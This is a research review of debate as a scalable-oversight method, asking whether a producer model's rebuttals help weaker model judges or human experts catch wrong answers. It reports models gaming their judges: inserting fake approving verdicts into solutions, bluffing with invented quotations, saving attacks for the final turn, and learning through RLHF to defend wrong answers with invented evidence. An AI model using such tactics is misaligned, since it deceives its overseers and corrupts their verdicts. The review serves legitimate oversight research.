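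The experiment had no critic, so it doesn't test a reply to criticism. But the same bias would make it easier for a true reply to persuade judges to accept faulty code, as in the earlier example of the −999 readings. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in experts, who find the answers easier to evaluate.

### Knowing the answer or deferring

In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable model while answering difficult questions. People using the model did better than either the model or people alone, which seemed to show that people can oversee a model simply by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the questions that tested factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent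 none.

They suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 70, while a model gets 75 right, with its errors spread evenly. If the person defers on the 60 questions they don't know, the model gets 45 of those right and the pair scores 85. The person has corrected ten of the model's 25 errors, all on questions they could already answer. As models improve, fewer of their errors will be on questions that people can already answer.

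The transcripts don't prove this account. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped. The pattern also didn't appear in the other task, timed QuALITY questions, where people could rarely know the answer in advance.

The reanalysis raises the standard that an oversight procedure should meet. Both debate studies used ordinary consultancy, which is a weaker baseline than a producer that picks its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight procedure than with a leading model arguing for the answer it chose.

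### Two sides without a reply

Both debate studies support letting people hear two sides, at least for non-experts. Neither shows what the rebuttals add, because every debate ran for its full three rounds and the judges ruled only before the first and after the last.

Evidence may have mattered more than refutation. Rahman and colleagues had two models look for persuasion strategies in the COVID-19 arguments. Both models found debaters presenting conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates, but pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. However, a debater can present conflicting evidence in a rebuttal as easily as in an opening argument.

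A smaller experiment included no replies. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer, earlier version of the AAAI paper, describes 192 people who each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read one argument for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model alone. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who had read them were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the people who read the arguments had less well-calibrated confidence. But if the result holds up, people can catch more of a model's mistakes after reading the opposing case, even when neither side replies.

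The simplest way to measure the effect of the rebuttals would be to ask judges for a ruling after every round. But judges may stick to a ruling they have already given, as scientific reviewers may with their first scores, and this could distort the result. Showing some judges only the opening arguments avoids the problem but requires many more people. If 58% of judges were right without the rebuttals and 63% with them, and each person judged one debate, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

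## Model judges with and without the rebuttal

In their 2024 paper, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on hidden-text tasks, mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. Debate beat ordinary consultancy, but the results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone on tasks where the judge could see all the material. They tested debate only as a way of reaching verdicts and did not use it to train models.

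In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported worse results on tasks with nothing hidden. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and let the models choose their own positions. Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Judges who saw only the answers, without any speeches, usually did as well or better. In one set of programming debates, where two models each defended their own program, the judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the programs alone.

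At the time they blamed the judges, who seemed to assume that one of two confident debaters must be right. In their later paper with Naman Goyal, they blamed faulty tests. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test expected nine dates for 1 to 10 January. A judge who accepted a program that returned ten was counted as fooled. Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 problems in the original collection. But faulty tests can't explain all eleven of debate's losses, because only eight of the sixteen comparisons used programming problems. At least three losses came from the puzzles.

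### An experiment that removes the rebuttals

The later paper, from May 2026, used other programming problems and stronger models. It also included the comparison that matters most here, between debates with and without rebuttals. A full debate had four steps:

1. The producer writes an answer.
2. The critic reads the answer, works through the problem, and agrees or disagrees, giving reasons.
3. Both sides write a speech at the same time. Each then reads the other's speech, and both write another.
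4. A weaker model reads the exchange and rules on whether the answer is correct.

In the version without rebuttals, the judge rules after the second step. The producer's answer is the same in both versions. The researchers also ran open consultancy, in which the producer defends its answer without a critic, and a version in which the judge sees only the answer.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and must produce the exact output grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole answer.

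Each of the five pairings used one model as producer and critic and a weaker one as judge. The gap in ability varied a lot between pairings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% of the programming problems, and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. Let A be the number of right answers accepted, R the number of wrong answers rejected, and E the total number of false acceptances and false rejections. Then

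macro-F1 = ½ [2A / (2A + E) + 2R / (2R + E)].

The first term is the F1 score for acceptance and the second is the F1 score for rejection.

| Producer and critic / judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
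| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Programs | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Programs | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so they treat the lower figure as more reliable.

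Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. The published error rates imply that the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, while Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% after a consultancy and still accepted 47% after a debate. False rejections hardly changed for either judge.

More text from the producer's side did not have the same effect. On the programming problems, the researchers tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score by 5.6 points.

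### What changed when the judge read the rebuttals

Adding the rebuttals changed macro-F1 by less than two points in every pairing. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues also counted the verdicts that changed in each direction. Together with the change in error rate, these counts show how the number of each kind of error changed.

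| Judge | Same verdict | Changed to accept | Changed to reject | Net change in false acceptances | Net change in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% | 22 | 14 | +8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% | 24 | 39 | −13 | +2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 104 | 28 | +37 | −39 |

Across all five pairings, the rebuttals changed 239 of 3,185 verdicts, 123 for the better and 116 for the worse. Accuracy rose by a net 0.2 percentage points, give or take about one point. The rebuttals also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

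The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, shows the danger of rebuttals most clearly. It accepted many more answers after reading the rebuttals, which removed 39 false rejections but added 37 false acceptances. Its accuracy barely changed, but the overall effect would be harmful in training, where false acceptances do more damage than false rejections.

The result for the three successful pairings should be read differently, because rebuttals had little to correct there. The critic objected in roughly 280 of 1,215 cases, and 87% of those objections were to wrong answers. After reading only the answer and the critique, the judges rejected about 34 right answers in total, so even perfect replies from the producer could have corrected only those 34 decisions.

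A reply has more to correct when the critic raises more false objections. About a third of the objections from Qwen3-4B's critic were false, so replies had more opportunity to help. But the Qwen3-4B judge couldn't tell good replies from bad ones, so this produced no gain.

The high agreement rates also include the many cases in which the critic and producer agreed from the start. The larger Qwen judge changed its verdict in 3.7% of all cases. That would be about 16% of disputes if every change had come from a disputed case, but the true share is lower because some changes came from undisputed cases. In a sample of those changes, the judge had accepted a correct program after the openings and then rejected it after the full exchange, often because it had invented a failing input and made arithmetic mistakes while tracing it.

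### When judges made use of the criticism

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge had to check the criticism itself.

In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to succeed. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was ahead by only 0.7 points of macro-F1.

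The researchers then gave the larger Qwen pairing a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that acted as producer and critic. The answers and speeches stayed the same. The judge's score on answers alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with the critique stayed at about 0.85. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. An expert who already judges answers about as well as the critic would probably see a similarly small gain.

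The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in 78–100% of the reviewed verdicts, whatever it had been shown. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person has verified these reviews, so the large drops are better evidence than the exact percentages.

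In both failing pairings, judges checked about twice as often after a full debate as after the critique alone (31% against 16% for gpt-oss, and 53% against 25% for Qwen3-4B). Rebuttals may therefore have drawn the judge's attention to the program. If so, the extra checking was not good enough to reliably improve accuracy.

One transcript in the paper's appendix shows how a judge can fail to use a good objection. The producer, gpt-oss-120B, submitted a short program that takes a number n. For n = 0, the program should print 1, but it prints 4. In its final speech, the critic pointed out that the program fails for n = 0, but mistakenly said it would print 0. An engineer could settle the matter by running the program once with n = 0.

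The judge could not run the program. In its table of test cases, it wrote that the program handles n = 0 separately and prints 1, but the program contains no such line. The judge also argued against a distorted version of the critic's earlier point and ignored the decisive fact in the critic's last speech. It then ruled with 99% confidence that the program was correct.

In two other transcripts, an honest reply failed to end the dispute. In the first, Opus 4.6 as critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle but misread the producer's grid and claimed that one row contained an illegal 7. The producer quoted the row, which had a 6 in that position, and the critic repeated its claim without rereading the grid. In the second, a Qwen critic traced a correct program but forgot that a counter decreases at the end of each pass through a loop. The producer pointed this out, and the critic repeated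 the same faulty trace. In both cases, the reply identified exactly what the judge needed to check. A person with the grid open could have settled the first dispute by looking at one cell.

It is less certain that judges in the successful pairings were checking the criticism. In a forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared verdicts when the critic was right with verdicts when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of that drop would occur with any judge, because critics tend to make mistakes on hard problems. But the researchers now suspect that judges often just approved the critic's conclusion, which a judge can do even after tracing a program at length.

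The experiment also can't separate the two conditions with only five pairings. Both held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so it is unclear what happens when a careful judge has a mediocre critic.

### A wider set of pairings

In June 2026 the researchers rewrote the post and added three pairings on mathematics problems. They had left mathematics out of the original paper because the models sometimes reached a correct final answer through bad reasoning. A critic that correctly attacks the reasoning can then mislead a judge who rules only on the answer.

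| Producer and critic / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals again brought no consistent benefit. The score rose by 1.9 points for gpt-oss but fell by 1.9 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 5.0 points for the smaller one. gpt-oss also scored slightly higher with rebuttals on programming problems, so they may help that judge slightly. But in both subjects they only brought its score back to about what it had been with no critique and no rebuttal.

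Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, including the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings in mathematics, but that count depends on using consultancy as the baseline. In all three mathematics pairings, reading the producer's defence lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points, mainly because judges accepted more wrong answers. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, full debate improved the score only for the larger Qwen pairing. Debate's apparent success in mathematics therefore comes partly from the critic limiting the harm caused by the producer's speeches, and omitting those speeches would also have avoided that harm.

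### Objections from readers

One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Judges score higher on this measure when they accept and reject in balanced proportions, and consultancy makes them accept more. If half the answers are right, a judge that rules at random will score 0.50 if it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 if it accepts 90%, although it is right half the time in both cases.

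The researchers replied that, for the larger Qwen pairing on programming problems, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. This difference accounts for about one point of debate's 14-point lead. They also reported plain accuracy, on which debate led consultancy by 10.9 points for Opus, 10.8 for Gemini and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. In mathematics, debate's lead for the larger Qwen pairing was only 2.5 points. The objection therefore makes debate's benefit look smaller in some cases but doesn't remove it. It doesn't affect the finding about rebuttals, which is just as clear from the count of changed verdicts.

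The same commenter said that a procedure in which the critic may agree sounds less like debate than like a "scaffolded grader", an automatic marker with extra steps. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They had told the critic that it would lose if it objected to an answer that the judge then accepted. This probably discouraged careless objections and so left the producer with fewer false ones to rebut. A critic with a stronger incentive to object might make rebuttals more useful. However, the procedure resembles ordinary code review more closely than an assigned-side debate does, since a reviewer is free to approve the code. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine the limits of debate as an oversight method in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

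Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models, so they might share blind spots. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families. A human expert would make different mistakes from the critic, and so should find it easier to notice when an objection is false.

### From a weaker model to an expert

The judge's instructions might have caused the null result. They included a warning that the producer's defence could be biased and an instruction to trace any disputed input independently, which could have led the judge to discount the rebuttals being tested. The researchers later removed the warning, along with other instructions to be sceptical, and reran the larger Qwen pairing. The judge scored 0.847 both with and without rebuttals, so the warning doesn't explain why rebuttals failed to help for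 that pairing.

A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the critic responded whenever the producer replied. A critic that repeated its mistake could have cancelled out a helpful reply, as happened with the misread grid. An engineer who received only the reply about the specification would be in a different position, though not necessarily a better one, because the critic could not answer a misleading reply.

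The producer also had no information in these tasks that the critic lacked. The judge had the full problem, so a reply could only point to something the judge could already see. In the sensor case, the reply about the specification may add a fact that the critic did not have. The null result is weak evidence about such replies. It may apply better to disputes over self-contained code, where the engineer can run a test instead of relying on either model.

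People may also respond differently from model judges. Carro and colleagues found that laypeople improved after reading debates that gave weaker models no consistent benefit, so rebuttals that do nothing for Qwen3-4B might still help a person. They might equally do more harm, since a fluent reply may persuade a person where a model judge simply follows the critic. The experiment also used fixed models, so it did not test whether rebuttals help when models are trained against the judge.

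For an organisation that has to choose a procedure now, these results favour showing the expert the answer and one independent critique, and requesting the model's reply only when the expert can't settle the objection directly. That would avoid most of the extra reading, because the critic raised no objection to about three-quarters of the answers in the strongest pairings.

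## Replies written to win the judge's vote

The producers in those experiments had only instructions to guide their replies. If a company also trains its model on adjudicators' verdicts, the model's incentives change. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and when the reward is the judge's vote, a reply that convinces the judge of a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that convinces the judge of a right answer.

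The most persuasive reply may be the true explanation when the answer is right. A wrong answer can't be defended that way, so training strengthens whatever else persuades the judge, such as a confident tone or a claim the judge can't check. In the sensor case, the producer might learn that engineers accept code more often when a reply cites a clause number, and start citing clauses that don't exist. In the earlier break-even calculation, this training raises the share of wrong answers that have a convincing reply.

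A critic can expose a reply written to win the judge's vote, but a critic trained on the same votes has a similar incentive to mislead. Showing the judge the model's reply might then protect right answers from false objections, or it might only give the model a second chance to mislead the judge.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One model played both producer and critic, and the judge never changed. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got 66.7% of the held-out ones right. The producer started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress, but kept them out of the debate training.

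The study compared three procedures. In "A" the judge reads only the solution, in "AB" the solution and a critique, and in "ABA" the solution, the critique and a rebuttal. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The producer's reward was r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for the producer gave them 0.75 and 0.25. A rebuttal received the same reward as the solution it defended. The producer was instructed to argue as hard as it could against the critique, and neither this instruction nor the reward encouraged it to concede.

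Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the writer lost reward in proportion to any excess. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. With the limits, however, a critic that finds a subtle error may not have room to explain it, and a producer may need more than 150 words to trace a program through a disputed input.

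To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let A and R again be the numbers of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and let F and J be the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections. Then

MCC = (A × R − F × J) / √[(A + F)(A + J)(R + F)(R + J)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 78% and its MCC is 0.44. If the producer becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 67 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 70%, but its MCC falls to 0.11.

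Without a critic, the producer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The share of the producer's solutions that were correct peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A producer trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

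The two-point gain is small. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes them too confident that debate did better. They put more weight on the stability, because a company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The producer that faced no critic learned to add remarks to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic, approving its own work. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%.

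In one problem, nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top of the pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The producer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The producer's solution included a made-up verdict from the critic: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge repeated the producer's argument and accepted the answer.

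### Rebuttals and the weakened judge

With the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in adding a rebuttal to the critique. This comparison comes from preliminary runs, and they give no figures for it, but they think the critique had already kept the judge's performance up. In one exchange without a rebuttal, the producer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic claimed that it had mishandled the case where one term is zero. The judge worked through that case itself and rejected the objection, so a reply might have added little.

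The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. With this judge, the MCC held up best when the producer could reply to the critique, less well with the critique alone, and worst with neither. The share of correct solutions followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced nearly as many correct solutions as training with the standard judge and a critique alone.

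This result is encouraging for rebuttals, because an engineer with ten minutes and an unfamiliar program is in a position somewhat like the weakened judge's. But it seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B, their weakest judge, became no more accurate after reading rebuttals. One possible reason is that DeepMind's weakened judge was a more capable model with less room to think, so it may still have been able to recognise a good reply.

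Some of the benefit may also have come from better first solutions rather than from the replies. The researchers noticed that the producer's first solutions improved under the procedure with a rebuttal. If those solutions were easier to judge, the MCC could have risen even if the judge had ignored every rebuttal. Judging the same exchanges again with the rebuttals removed would separate the two effects.

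Neither side learned to argue as the researchers had hoped. Critics facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed. They invented quotations, falsely claimed that the producer had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Their valid objections were almost always about copying errors. When the producer was allowed a rebuttal, it also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge, which had been easily swayed without rebuttals, paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttals may have worked mainly by making the judge less ready to believe a bluff. An engineer with the code open could expose an invented quotation faster by searching for it than by reading a rebuttal.

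In one exchange, the problem gave two equations, y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ, and asked about x + y. The producer correctly found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. The critic named no error, but asked the judge to look closely at a derivative the producer had calculated. One version of the critic's instructions recommended this when the critic couldn't find a mistake. The producer replied that the derivative was correct and that the criticism was "baseless", and the judge ruled in the producer's favour.

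The verdict was right, but the reply gave the judge little to check. Substituting the first equation into the second is enough to find x, so the answer doesn't depend on the derivative. A reply that pointed this out would have settled the dispute whether or not the judge could follow the calculus.

Instructions did little to restrain the critic or the producer. The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like a critic with more combative instructions. The reward could also override bad instructions: when the researchers told the producer to give convincing wrong answers, training led it back to solving the problems correctly. So a company that asks its model for honest replies can't count on them if training rewards the model for winning.

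Honest persuasion was also hard to learn. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that alone. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. An honest producer replying to a false criticism would face the same difficulty.

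### Choosing the most persuasive of many replies

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from many generated texts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts in all, at a cost of around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers then favoured the solutions and rebuttals that raised this probability and the critiques that lowered it.

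Selection resembles training because it also makes the outputs that the judge prefers more common. Suppose there are N texts, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest. If the researchers draw n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the best, they end up with the text ranked k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Drawing ten times from 50 texts and keeping the one the judge likes best yields the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. But selection can only pick out tricks the model already uses occasionally, whereas long training can produce new ones.

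The main experiment used only 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. The researchers chose questions that the model solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy while increasing the producer's chance of winning, the pattern that judge hacking produces. The general trends were the same on 30 other questions that the researchers had picked more randomly.

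Choosing especially persuasive critiques and rebuttals over ordinary ones made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals came from averaging the judge's scores over many of them, which reduces noise. An engineer who reads a single reply doesn't get the benefit of averaging, so a rebuttal may help less in practice than it did in the study.

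The researchers also checked whether the gains came merely from using more text. They let the producer think for longer before answering, up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. This control tests whether debate is a good use of computing power, but not whether the judge needed a reply in particular, because no judge read a second critique in its place.

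The researchers don't explain why rebuttals did harm on the Lean proofs. One possible reason is that invented theorems looked as good to the judge as real ones. Lean proofs often rely on named theorems from a large library, and when the critic said that a theorem didn't exist, the producer had instructions to give its actual name and explain why the use was valid. The judge couldn't look anything up and had to answer yes or no in one word. An expert could settle the dispute more easily by running the proof through Lean.

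At least two differences could explain why rebuttals helped on programming problems here but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Arcadia Alignment forbade either side to concede, so the critic attacked every right solution and the producer had many false objections to answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and in their stronger pairings it made few false objections. The two groups also measured different things. Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was right, which can improve if the judge scores right solutions slightly higher than wrong ones, even if it would accept nearly every solution. An expert ruling on a single answer has to decide correctly whether to accept it.

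A program in one of the transcripts shows how a truthful rebuttal could mislead a judge. The program uses an incorrect formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network with N arms of M points each. For two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. A strong critique used this case and gave the right value as 4, and the judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero. A weaker critique worked through the same case, got 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct.

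The right value is 5, so both critics had miscalculated. The first step always reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more steps on average. The producer could truthfully reply that the strong critique's value of 4 is wrong. A judge who dismissed the objection for that reason would accept a faulty program, although the critic had found a case in which it fails. A judge who finds an error in a critic's calculation should therefore redo the calculation before accepting the producer's answer.

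### When the critic has the last word

In another 2026 experiment, a team trained the open model Qwen3-30B on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as judge. The producer's solutions improved more than they did without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language.

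In one version, the critic spoke again after the producer's reply. The critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in its final turn, when the producer could no longer answer. The adjudicator could avoid this by ignoring objections that first appear in the last turn, or by having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve and assess most of its problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In DeepMind's experiment, both the producer and the critic still had room to improve at the mathematics.

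That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit. A 768-token critique can run to several hundred words, far more than the 150 DeepMind allowed. The two experiments differed in difficulty, length limits and models, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

### Whether people are as easy to win over

All of these judges were models. There is also evidence on how well AI systems persuade people, though not from disputes with a critic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The experts did the persuading, and their audience was online survey participants. The experts included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours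 and could earn cash bonuses.

Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The models' lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

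The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

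More claims generally meant more persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These results are a reason to limit the length of replies shown to human adjudicators as well as to model judges. An engineer could check two or three claims in a short reply, but not 37. A limit also leaves less room for an honest explanation, so it doesn't favour the truth by itself.

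Settling a dispute over an answer differs from discussing a policy. People can disagree about a policy even when they agree on the facts, so someone who becomes more favourable to it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The participants also heard only one side and had no simple test to settle the matter. An engineer, however, can run the averaging function on an empty list and look up the clause in the specification, and even a fluent reply can fail those checks if it is false.

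In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader argued for one of the options, which was wrong about half the time. The quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web. They chose Claude's option 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

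It was still much easier to persuade people of the truth than of a falsehood, but Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. People accepted true advice more often than false advice by 49.8 percentage points with human persuaders and by 42.9 with Claude. Claude was therefore less useful as a guide to the right answer, even though it was more persuasive. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, so engineers who rule on many replies from one producer might also become more cautious.

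Being able to run a test doesn't remove the risk, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found with small models of 7 billion parameters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first observed that people checking programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average. As a stand-in for human approval, they then trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest available tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs it wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

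After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students accepted incorrect programs 18.3 points more often. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

The same researchers also trained a model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, which is closer to writing a reply. Evaluators had three minutes and could read the passage. After training with a reward based on earlier human judgments of such arguments, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, although no one had instructed it to mislead and the researchers had not designed the reward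 to encourage deception.

Neither task included a critic, who might have supplied the test or the line of text that the evaluators missed. In the sensor case, an engineer who tries the function on two or three ordinary lists will see correct averages and overlook the −999 readings. If the company then trains the producer on that engineer's approvals, it rewards code whose faults don't show up in ordinary tests and replies that discourage further testing. The company could avoid this by not training on the engineers' rulings, or by using only those that a later, more thorough check has confirmed.

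## Authors' replies to reviewers in science

In peer review, unlike in most of these experiments, real experts routinely read a producer's reply to criticism. The best-documented cases are computer science conferences, which are often a paper's final place of publication. Several reviewers each read a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and give it a score. The authors then write a response, called a rebuttal. The reviewers read it, may discuss it with the authors and with one another, and may revise their scores. An area chair, who oversees reviewing for a group of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion before the final decision. At ICML, a large machine learning conference, the 2026 exchange had three turns of up to 5,000 characters each: the authors' rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' follow-up.

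A reviewer differs from the engineer mainly in being both critic and judge. In the sensor case, the equivalent would be asking the model that raised the objection about empty lists to rule on the reply. A reviewer who accepts a reply may have to admit that their criticism was wrong, whereas the engineer didn't make the criticism and has nothing to retract. The area chair is closer to a third party, having written neither the paper nor the reviews. But area chairs normally see the reviewers' revised scores as well as the replies, so they seldom judge a reply entirely independently.

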